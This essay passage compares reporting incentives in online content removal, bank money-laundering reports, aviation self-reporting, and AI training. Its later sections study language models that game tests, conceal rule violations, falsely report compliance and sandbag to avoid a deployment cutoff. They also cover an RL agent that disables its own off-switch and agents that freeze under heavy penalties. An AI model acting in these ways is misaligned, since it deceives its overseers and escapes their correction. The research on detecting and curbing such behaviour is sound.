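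The platforms' first reports under NetzDG suggest that the companies did not delete everything to be safe. They rejected a large majority of users' complaints, according to HIIG, and Twitter acted on only about 11%. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* adds that most removals enforced the platforms' own standards, which were stricter than German law.

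These findings rule out the most extreme prediction but not moderate over-deletion. If only 2% of the complaints to Twitter concerned unlawful posts, acting on 11% would mean deleting more than four lawful posts for every unlawful one. Platforms may also have tightened their own standards because of the law.

One reason for the restraint may be that the risk of a fine was low. Digiday's *Like taking a sledgehammer to fix a wristwatch* reports that the German authorities had expected 25,000 complaints about platforms and 500 fine proceedings a year, but had received fewer than 400 complaints by May 2018. Some observers instead suspected that platforms were deleting so much that people had little left to complain about. The low number of complaints is consistent with both explanations.

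### When deleting too much is right

Defenders of these laws argue that slow removal harms people who have no other protection. An evaluation of a voluntary European code had found that companies removed 70% of the hate speech reported to them within 24 hours, but German lawmakers still thought the companies deleted too little, according to the Council of Europe. On intimate images, the FTC (2026) quotes Ferguson as arguing that the American law gives children and families recourse against exploitation and extortion.

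His case is strong because one error does much more harm than the other. Once other people have copied an intimate image, its subject may never get rid of it, while someone whose lawful picture is removed can often post it elsewhere. If leaving up an unlawful image does 50 times as much harm as removing a lawful one, a platform should remove any image with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. That policy would be right even if most of the images it removed were lawful.

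This reasoning is weaker for insults to politicians, where the harm of delay is usually smaller and the deleted comment may matter to a public debate. It also assumes that requests are honest. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes that whether an image breaks the law can depend on whether its subject had already shown it in public and whether it concerns a public matter. A moderator can't tell from a picture of a naked person whether that person agreed to its publication. A politician can exploit that uncertainty to suppress a lawful but embarrassing photograph, and a larger fine won't help the moderator recognize that the request is dishonest.

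A platform could hide a reported image at once and restore it if the person who posted it shows that it is lawful. The victim would get quick protection, and a mistaken removal would last days instead of forever. Copyright law's counter-notice procedure works roughly this way. Intimate images would need a more careful procedure, since a victim should not have to argue with an abusive former partner to keep her picture offline.

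### "Crying wolf"

Banks report suspicious transfers to the authorities. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) argues that too many reports can leave investigators knowing as little as if they had received none.

In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect sign of whether the money is being laundered. It then decides whether to file a report. Its staff can't fit everything they know into a short form, so investigators learn only whether the bank thought the transfer worth reporting. They then decide how hard to investigate. If they prove laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine, but it never pays one for reporting a lawful transfer.

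As an invented example of how this goes wrong, suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transfers are laundering. If the bank monitors them all, it sees warning signs in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the 900 lawful ones. A transfer with warning signs therefore has a 31% chance of being laundering (80 out of 260), and one without them has a 2.7% chance (20 out of 740). Monitoring costs the bank half a unit per transfer, and each report costs 1 unit.

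Investigators put more effort into transfers that are more likely to be laundering. Suppose their chance of finding out whether a transfer is laundering is twice the probability that it is. If the bank reports only transfers with warning signs, investigators will find out the truth about 62% of the reported transfers and 5.4% of the others.

The bank then has to decide whether to report a transfer without warning signs. If it stays silent, the chance of a fine is 2.7% × 5.4%, or about 0.15%. With a fine of 300, its expected loss is 0.44 units, which is less than the cost of a report, so it stays silent. With a fine of 1,000, its expected loss is 1.46 units, so it reports the transfer and would report every other one too.

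| Fine | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reported transfers that are laundering | Chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer | Laundering cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 20 |
| 300 | 260 | 31% | 62% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |

Without a fine, the bank neither monitors nor reports, so investigators must treat every transfer as having a 10% chance of being laundering. With a fine of 1,000, they are no better off, because the bank reports every transfer without identifying which are more suspicious. The bank also spends 1,500 units on monitoring and reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve," after the economic theory that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

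The authorities could lower the fine or charge the bank for each report. If a fee raised the cost of a report from 1 unit to 2, the bank would no longer report transfers without warning signs, even with a fine of 1,000. It would still monitor, because otherwise it could not report the dangerous ones. Takáts suggests that the government could pay the fees back to the banking industry as a whole, so they would discourage needless reports without becoming a tax on banks.

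He also finds that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators then work harder whatever the bank does, so they are more likely to find a transfer that it failed to report. In the example, the highest fine that doesn't make the bank report everything is about 680. If the harm rises by half, that limit drops to about 460. Lawmakers who raise fines because laundering has become more dangerous may therefore push banks into reporting everything.

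### Evidence from the United States and Italy

Takáts finds that American fines and reports both rose steeply after 1996, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Annual bank reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, complained that banks were filing them whether or not they suspected anything.

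The pattern fits the model, but a national trend can have many causes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, prosecutors may have moved staff from laundering cases to other work. Takáts also relies on estimates that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and nobody can measure that amount precisely.

A more careful comparison, from Italy, goes against him. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the additional reports were not all poor. Greater pressure therefore doesn't always dilute the information. In the model, too, a moderate fine improves reporting, so Italian banks may not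 have reached the point where more pressure does harm.

### What investigators do with the reports

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the previous year's reports, according to FinCEN, so a few compliance departments strongly influence the total.

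FinCEN's figures suggest that the reports are of some use. Officials searched its database almost 64 million times in 2025, and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched it in 94% of their cases. In a satisfaction survey answered by about 1,400 users, 91% of those who search the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring illegal activity. But FinCEN warns that the response rate was low, and people who find the database useful may have been more likely to answer.

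According to the IRS figures, the database held at least one filing about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases investigators opened, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. These figures include routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Investigators seem to use the database mostly to look up people they already suspect.

This means Takáts's argument applies less well to today's system. A thousand false reports make a real one hard to notice when investigators rely on reports to alert them to crimes, but an investigator who searches the database for a suspect's name won't see most of the reports about innocent people. False reports therefore do less to hide the guilty than his model implies, except in investigations that start with a report. They still take up bank staff's time and leave innocent people's finances in the database, which 464 agencies can search.

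### What US authorities changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had only ever encouraged banks to keep such records, but bankers complained that the authorities expected "an increasingly onerous level of documentation," according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The regulators also said that banks do not have to separately review a customer after each report, and that a transaction close to $10,000 is not suspicious just because of its size.

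The change in paperwork could matter more than it seems. FinCEN has estimated that a report takes a bank employee between half an hour and three hours. If explaining a decision not to file takes as long, the bank saves no time by not filing, and filing protects it from a fine. Dropping the explanation gives the bank a reason not to file, much as a fee on each report would.

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. Once a bank had properly established its program against money laundering, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. Takáts had similarly proposed a period in which banks that report well would not face fines. FinCEN's plan was still a proposal in late October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter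 or weaker. The model partly supports those who fear weaker supervision, since banks with too little to fear stop monitoring.

FinCEN also proposed rules that month for paying whistleblowers. National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* argues that employees had little reason to tell regulators when their bank deliberately failed to file reports. If the payments work, banks that don't file will be more likely to get caught, which will give them a reason to file more. The two proposals could therefore have opposite effects on how much banks file.

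Other changes would affect which transactions banks have to record or report, but would not penalize banks for filing useless reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that he was considering raising reporting thresholds and giving banks some credit for how long they have known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. In November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect details of smaller cross-border transfers, as Keely (2026) reports in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

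### Closing accounts

A bank can avoid both reports and fines by closing a risky customer's account. Suppose a shop that sends migrants' wages abroad earns its bank $2,000 a year, and each report about the shop costs the bank $100. If the bank files 10 reports a year, it still makes $1,000. If higher fines lead it to file 30, it loses $1,000 and has a reason to close the account, even if every transfer was lawful.

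Bankers call this "de-risking," and money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones have often complained about it. The number of lawful customers who lose accounts because of the fines is hard to establish. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him, so a customer who loses his account can't easily find out whether the bank suspected him or made too little money from him. Some closed accounts also belong to real launderers.

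New rules could add to the problem. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed confirming that banks may ask for more information about the immigration status of people who own companies. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that the changes raise concerns about discrimination. A bank that expects trouble over such customers might find it easier to turn them away than to ask about their immigration status.

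The fine leads the bank to report more, because reporting protects it, and then makes the shop less attractive to serve, because every transfer is one the bank could miss. A website can respond in the same way, first by deleting more of its users' pictures and then by no longer accepting pictures. In Los Angeles, making an arrest risked punishment, so arrests fell. When failing to report is punished instead, reports rise and the business that needs reporting shrinks.

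The two effects can also work against each other. Customers who lose their accounts may turn to informal networks such as hawala, where brokers transfer money for clients, usually without a proper paper trail. Lawful customers then face more inconvenience and risk, and investigators stop receiving reports about the unlawful ones.

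## Reporting one's own errors, in aviation and in language models

Pilots and air traffic controllers have to report their own errors, whereas banks report their customers. A controller who lets two aircraft pass too close together may be the only person who noticed. She may lose her job if she reports it, and probably won't face any consequences if she doesn't. Penalizing such errors mostly deters people from reporting them, just as penalties may have led Indian loan officers to hide defaults behind new loans. The errors continue, and colleagues don't learn what caused them, such as a confusing radio instruction.

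### What it costs to report an error

Suppose the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the controller's error without a report from her, the penalty is 50 points, and writing a report takes effort worth 1 point. How many points she loses depends on what the authority does with reports.

| How the authority treats her report | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes the error she describes | 51 | 5 |
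| Never uses the report against her | 6 | 5 |
| Never uses it against her, and waives the penalty if it discovers the error another way | 1 | 5 |

If an aviation authority punishes the errors that people report, someone who has made an error will almost certainly keep quiet. If the authority promises not to use her report against her, she loses almost nothing by reporting, so she will report if she cares even slightly about preventing the next near-collision. If the authority also waives the penalty for people who report, reporting protects her, and she gains by doing it even if she doesn't care about safety at all.

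### The American reporting system

In *Learning from Incidents* (2007), Christensen, a director at Denmark's aviation authority, traces the first American reporting system to a crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started the system the following April. In August 1975 it arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if the regulator never learned who they were.

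NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and it sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter as a receipt. NASA says its analysts are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency will not use the reports, or anything derived from them, to penalize anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

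The receipt becomes useful if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example because a controller saw it on radar. The pilots' association AOPA points out that a pilot can still get the waiver in that case. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacks the competence to fly.
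- The FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

A finding of violation counts against a pilot even when the FAA waives the penalty, so in effect she can use the waiver only once in five years. She also can't be sure the waiver will apply. Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but ruled that his conduct was not "inadvertent" either, so he lost the waiver. NASA asks people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and it passes on any it receives with the names still attached.

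### Denmark's change of law

Danish pilots and controllers had no such protection in the 1990s. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in their reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen by half since 1996. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers were not reporting, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter.

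A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, forbade the authorities to disclose the reports, and protected people from prosecution based on what they reported. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, a controller who reports within 72 hours is immune from criminal and disciplinary penalties, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report can lead to a fine, and breaking the confidentiality rule is also an offense.

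The best-known figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 15 reports all concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, while the 980 also covered technical faults and small deviations from procedure. Reports of lost separation roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

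Official figures also show a broad increase. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) counts 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control. Reports of operational problems in flight, which mostly came from pilots, rose by more than 75%. The increase lasted, and by March 2007 the Danish authority had received 20,722 reports, about 3,700 a year.

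The law protected people who reported and threatened those who didn't, so the increase can't show how much the protection achieved by itself. The earlier fall helps separate the two effects, because in 1997 the authorities exposed people's reports without changing the duty to report. Other countries have had similar experiences. Dekker and Laursen write that reports drop dramatically, or stop altogether, when a court case threatens to expose the people who filed them.

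The risk of prosecution can discourage people from reporting their errors even if nobody is punished. Moxon describes a 1998 incident in Amsterdam, where a Delta Air Lines crew had to abandon a takeoff because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, cited the case as an example of how prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture.

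### Why more reports do not mean more errors

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. If controllers make 100 errors and report 15% of them, the authority receives 15 reports. If they make 60 errors the next year and report 75% of them, it receives 45, so reports triple even though errors fall by 40%.

In the year that reporting became safe, Danish controllers probably began to report losses of separation that they would previously have kept to themselves. They are unlikely to have become three times worse at keeping aircraft apart that year. But the counts can't be used to tell whether errors fell, because nobody knows how many went unreported before 2001. A manager who treats a rising count as a sign of worse work brings back a penalty for reporting.

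The severity of the reported events is more informative than the number of reports. *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, notes that most reports in a healthy system concern minor events. If people report only what they could not have hidden, a much larger share of their reports will concern serious events.

Reports can also lead to fewer errors. Danish reports revealed many cases in which aircraft had entered a runway without permission or nearly done so, mainly in leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The rise may have come from pilots paying more attention to the problem. The fall is harder to explain by underreporting, because the total number of reports stayed high,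 though pilots could have grown tired of reporting this particular error.

### Whether immunity weakens accountability

In the controller's example, the waiver cuts the expected penalty for an error from 5 points to 1, so she has less reason to avoid errors. A careless controller could also use it to escape deserved punishment. The Global Aviation Information Network agrees that a blanket amnesty would be wrong, because employees would not find it credible and many people would think it unjust.

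The psychologist James Reason, in his foreword to the network's report, criticizes the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s for ignoring people who willfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. He supports a "just culture," in which an organization and its staff agree in advance which conduct deserves punishment. According to Reason, aviation organizations that have tried this consider only about 10% of the actions behind bad events blameworthy, so people can report most of the rest without fear.

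The line between errors that should be punished and errors that shouldn't is hard to draw. New Zealand's aviation authority tries to punish only recklessness, but the country's law also covers carelessness. The authority believes this is why many people there hesitate to report their own errors.

An authority gives up little by granting immunity for an inadvertent error that nobody else would have found. A penalty can't do much to prevent a slip of attention, and the authority could not have punished an error it never heard about. The authority gives up more when someone else has already reported the error. Under the Danish rules, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller still keeps her immunity as long as she reports it too.

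Under the Danish system, an employer can still act on what it learns from a report. It can retrain the controller, restrict which positions she works or withdraw her certification, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment. A controller who loses her job may see little difference between the two, and fear of that could still keep some people from reporting. But without this exception, the employer would have to let a controller keep working even after her own reports showed she was incompetent.

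The public also gives up some information, because journalists can't read the individual reports and the authority publishes only anonymous summaries. This loss is real, but public access to the reports after 1997 had halved the number the authority received.

### Confessions from language models

Training can also teach a language model to hide its errors. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program and rewards it when the program passes some tests. The model may write code that passes the tests without doing what the developer asked. If it loses the reward whenever it reports this, training will push it not to report it.

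OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to remove that penalty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second text, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer was supposed to follow, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. It concerns the model's conduct, whereas other methods train models to state how confident they are.

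A separate program scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model turns itself in.

Suppose a model has earned 1 point by tricking the tests. Admitting the trick has a 90% chance of earning another point, and denying it has a 50% chance because a denial sometimes fools the judge. If the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, the model averages 1.9 points when it admits the trick and 1.5 when it denies it. If admitting the trick canceled the point for the answer, the model would average only 0.9 points for admitting it and still 1.5 for denying it.

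In this setup, a model does better by being honest whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. Barak and colleagues expect this to usually be so. A model that used a trick can show exactly what it did, and the judge has to check only that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

### What the tests found

OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with a required number of words, and the judge scored both its answers and its confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by writing a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

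In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of the cases and about 9% if it misbehaved in half. OpenAI says that almost all of these failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake.

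Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say this was to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. But a developer would most need to know the motive, since a wrong answer alone could be an ordinary mistake.

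Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In some tests, a monitoring program did better with the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working toward an answer, than with its confession. But penalizing admissions in this reasoning can reduce them without changing the model's conduct.

Confession training also depends on whether the judge can understand the misconduct. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle trick in 1% of cases if the model kept quiet, but would misunderstand an honest explanation in 5%. The model would then get more reward for keeping quiet than for confessing honestly. The word-count experiment doesn't test this, because a judge that can't count can still understand an admission that the counts are wrong. OpenAI used relatively little computing power and data, and calls its work a proof of concept.

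### When training ignores honesty

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's honesty unpredictable. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The model admitted about 68% of its failures before training and between 26% and 90% afterward, depending on the run. Half of the runs ended above the starting level and half below. The share of puzzles solved varied less, from 34% to 49%. In another test, tiny differences in how computers rounded numbers were enough to move the share of failures admitted between 19% and 85%.

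The training also penalized honesty by accident. The method compares several responses to the same puzzle and makes the text of the worse ones less likely. Admissions of failure appear mainly in failed responses, so training discourages them along with the wrong answers. All 517 relevant groups of responses had this bias. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting admissions from this penalty raised the share of failures that the model admitted by 19 percentage points on average. Larger experiments did not show that the exemption reliably made the runs more alike, so the accidental penalty does not explain most of the variation between runs.

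Feng and colleagues got more consistent honesty by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior when it failed. The small models then solved fewer puzzles, although a larger one solved slightly more. A clear rule also made behavior more consistent. When training didn't specify when to use the phrase "Thanks for the question," its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs ended up following the rule perfectly. These results give developers some reason to reward honest reports directly instead of hoping that honesty survives training.

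Models that do ordinary work differ widely in whether they admit breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) wrote after breaking one. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, but they had only 10 and 5 cases. Models with more violations tended to disclose them less often.

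Ignorance probably explains little of this kind of silence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied 467 cases in which agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the task's requirements, and in 35% it considered whether anyone would notice. OpenAI, by contrast, attributes most missing confessions to confusion. Separate rewards may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

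### Honesty that depends on the score

A model may report honestly only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of an OpenAI model different beliefs about what a grader would reward. When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises in 9% of cases, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A model that is asked to confess learns that someone is scoring its honesty, so honest confessions don't guarantee honest reports elsewhere.

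Rewarding every admission, true or not, would let a model earn points by confessing to things it had not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four habits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models confessed in response to 0 to 2.5%. One of the habits was inventing citations, which language models often do without special training, so some of these confessions may have been true. OpenAI's judge scores whether the confession is accurate, so a false admission should lose points.

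Confession training could also change the model's answers even when confessions and answers are rewarded separately, because both kinds of training adjust the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that developers switch off while the model writes its answer.

### How far the error itself is forgiven

In both approaches, reporting an error doesn't increase the penalty for it, but aviation regulators forgive more. If OpenAI's judge catches a fault in the answer, the model loses reward for it whether or not it confesses. The FAA may waive the penalty even for a violation it discovered on its own. The incentive to report also differs, since a model earns reward for an honest confession, while a pilot gets protection in case someone else reports her.

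The separation can also fail later, if developers use confessions to decide which behavior to penalize in the next round of training. A model could then do better again by leaving things out, much as Danish pilots and controllers reported less once outsiders could read their reports. Developers could instead use the confessions to repair the tests that rewarded cheating. Danish air traffic investigators do something similar when they interview the controller, replay the radar recordings, and recommend changes to prevent the same incident from happening to someone else.

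## Learning agents that stop moving to avoid penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which can be negative. Its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. After a batch of attempts, the training method changes the policy so that actions followed by higher total rewards become more likely. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task, so it learns only from what it tries. If designers penalize harmful actions but not inaction, the agent can end up doing nothing.

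### A penalty that stops a beginner from learning

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy lobby. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision. Early in training it collides in 30% of its attempts and arrives in the rest, so an attempt averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 points. Standing still earns 0, so training pushes the robot to stop trying. With practice it might have cut its collisions to 2%, which would have raised the average to 9.8 − 1 = 8.8 points.

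With these rewards and penalties, crossing is worthwhile only if the robot collides in fewer than one attempt in six. That may be a sensible standard for a machine that could knock someone over, but the robot can reach it only by practicing, and the penalty discourages practice. Indian loan officers had a similar problem, because they learned little about new borrowers from the small loans that felt safe.

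Practice could still gain more points than it loses. If the collision rate fell steadily from 30% to 2% over 1,000 attempts, the robot would lose about 1,900 points before crossing became worthwhile, and gain about 2,300 afterward. A human trainee might accept the early losses for the later gain. Common training methods don't account for that gain, because they compare the rewards from recent attempts, in which standing still scored better. Training usually adds some randomness to an agent's actions, so the robot may still set off occasionally, but a few chance attempts may not teach it enough. A language model that stops answering questions can lose its training signal in the same way.

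### Adding the penalty later

One fix is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the robot improves. If the penalty for a collision were only 10 points at first, the robot's early attempts would be worth 4 points each, and training would keep it moving.

Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this with simulated robots that use a camera to search rooms for an object. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot found the object without hitting anything. In the two-stage versions, the robot practiced for 1 million attempts without a collision penalty and then for 2 million with one. The best version also had a module that learned to predict collisions during the first stage. Wang and colleagues then ran a real robot, with a different navigation program, 15 times for each kind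 of training.

| Training | Success in simulation | Successes in 15 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% | 0 |
| Penalty from the start | 61.2% | 1 |
| Penalty added later | 63.3% | 4 |
| Penalty added later, with collision prediction | 65.3% | 12 |

In simulation, applying the penalty from the start produced a gain so small that it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious behavior but don't report how often the robots stood still. The simulated robots also lost 0.1 points per collision when the penalty applied from the start and 0.5 when it came later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In the real trials, the largest difference came from the collision predictor, which helped the robot tell a safe step from a dangerous one.

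Other engineers tie the penalty to the agent's progress. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots, a collision becomes more likely to end an attempt as the robot gets better at reaching its goal. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes simulated drivers whose penalties for crashing rise during training while their reward for progress fades to zero.

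Phasing in the penalty doesn't prevent collisions early in training, so the robot needs a simulator or another place where they do no harm. A robot that keeps learning after it moves to an unfamiliar building may also become partly a beginner again, this time under the full penalty.

### Penalties for side effects

A robot can do harm that its designers never thought to penalize, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. In the late 2010s, researchers proposed penalizing agents for any large effect on their surroundings. An agent that does nothing avoids this penalty, so a heavy enough penalty makes inaction the best policy.

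*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty of β × d from the agent's reward. Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and β sets how heavily that counts. Relative reachability calculates d by checking whether the agent could still reach each possible state of a small simulated world. In the simplest version, d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

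In one test, a box blocked the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move cost 1 point. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay forever. A slightly longer route pushed it to the side. Suppose the short route takes 5 moves and puts 50% of states out of reach, while the long one takes 7 moves and puts 20% out of reach. (These figures are invented.)

| β | Push the box into the corner | Push the box to the side | Stand still | Best choice |
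|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 0 | Corner |
| 30 | 30 | 37 | 0 | Side |
| 300 | −105 | −17 | 0 | Stand still |

In the experiment, an agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, and an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty's weight, β, between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best in each test. Their results show that a suitable weight existed, but a designer who can't test the agent first would have to guess it.

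The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline used to measure its effects. When the baseline was the world's starting state, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. The agent made a different mistake when the baseline was a world in which it had never acted. It rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

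Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could earn by pursuing that goal from now on, first if it takes the action it is considering and then if it does nothing. The penalty adds up the differences, whether they are gains or losses:

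reward − λ × (total change in attainable reward ÷ total attainable reward after doing nothing).

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Reaching the goal earned 1 point in four of them, and rescuing a vase earned 1 point in the fifth. With 30 random goals and λ at 0.67, an agent that planned several steps ahead got the best result in all five. An ordinary agent did so in only two. In the other three, it pushed a box into a corner, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch.

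When λ was above 1, the agent never finished by reaching the goal. Arriving ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing from any of its extra goals. The total change therefore equaled the total attainable reward, and arriving was worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 points when λ is 0.67 but −0.5 when λ is 1.5. The penalty applied to completing the task even if the agent harmed nothing on the way.

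In the off-switch test, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so inaction was the right outcome. A simpler agent that didn't plan ahead left the switch alone only when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could avoid releasing an agent that is too reckless by lowering λ just until the agent becomes useful.

Starting with too much caution makes sense if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. If spilling coffee is judged against a crash, the agent receives no penalty for the spill. They suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

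### Ending the attempt early

Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step, even when it does nothing, so that it won't waste time. But failing quickly can then bring a smaller total penalty than succeeding slowly.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses a gridworld in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it either reaches safety or falls off a cliff. If the cliff is 1 step away and safety is 9 steps away, the agent loses 1 point by falling and 9 by reaching safety. It therefore scores higher by falling, an extreme form of withdrawal, unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 8 points for the fall.

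In early runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target among pillars, and a collision ended the attempt. One version of the policy came to collide every time. The paper describes this as a failure to learn, but penalties may have contributed. In the published version of the task, the arm loses points at every step for the time it takes and its distance from the target. If the early runs used the same penalties, hitting a pillar was a quick way to stop them. In the final experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars and lost points for each step it spent inside one.

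Rewards can have this effect even without a penalty for each step. Turner and colleagues mention a video-game agent that learned to die before entering a level where points were harder to earn at first.

### Capping harm instead of pricing it

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on expected harm, such as collisions in 5% of attempts, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit. Lagrangian methods, one common approach, raise the penalty while harm is above the limit and lower it while harm is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether to deduct 10 points or 50 for a collision.

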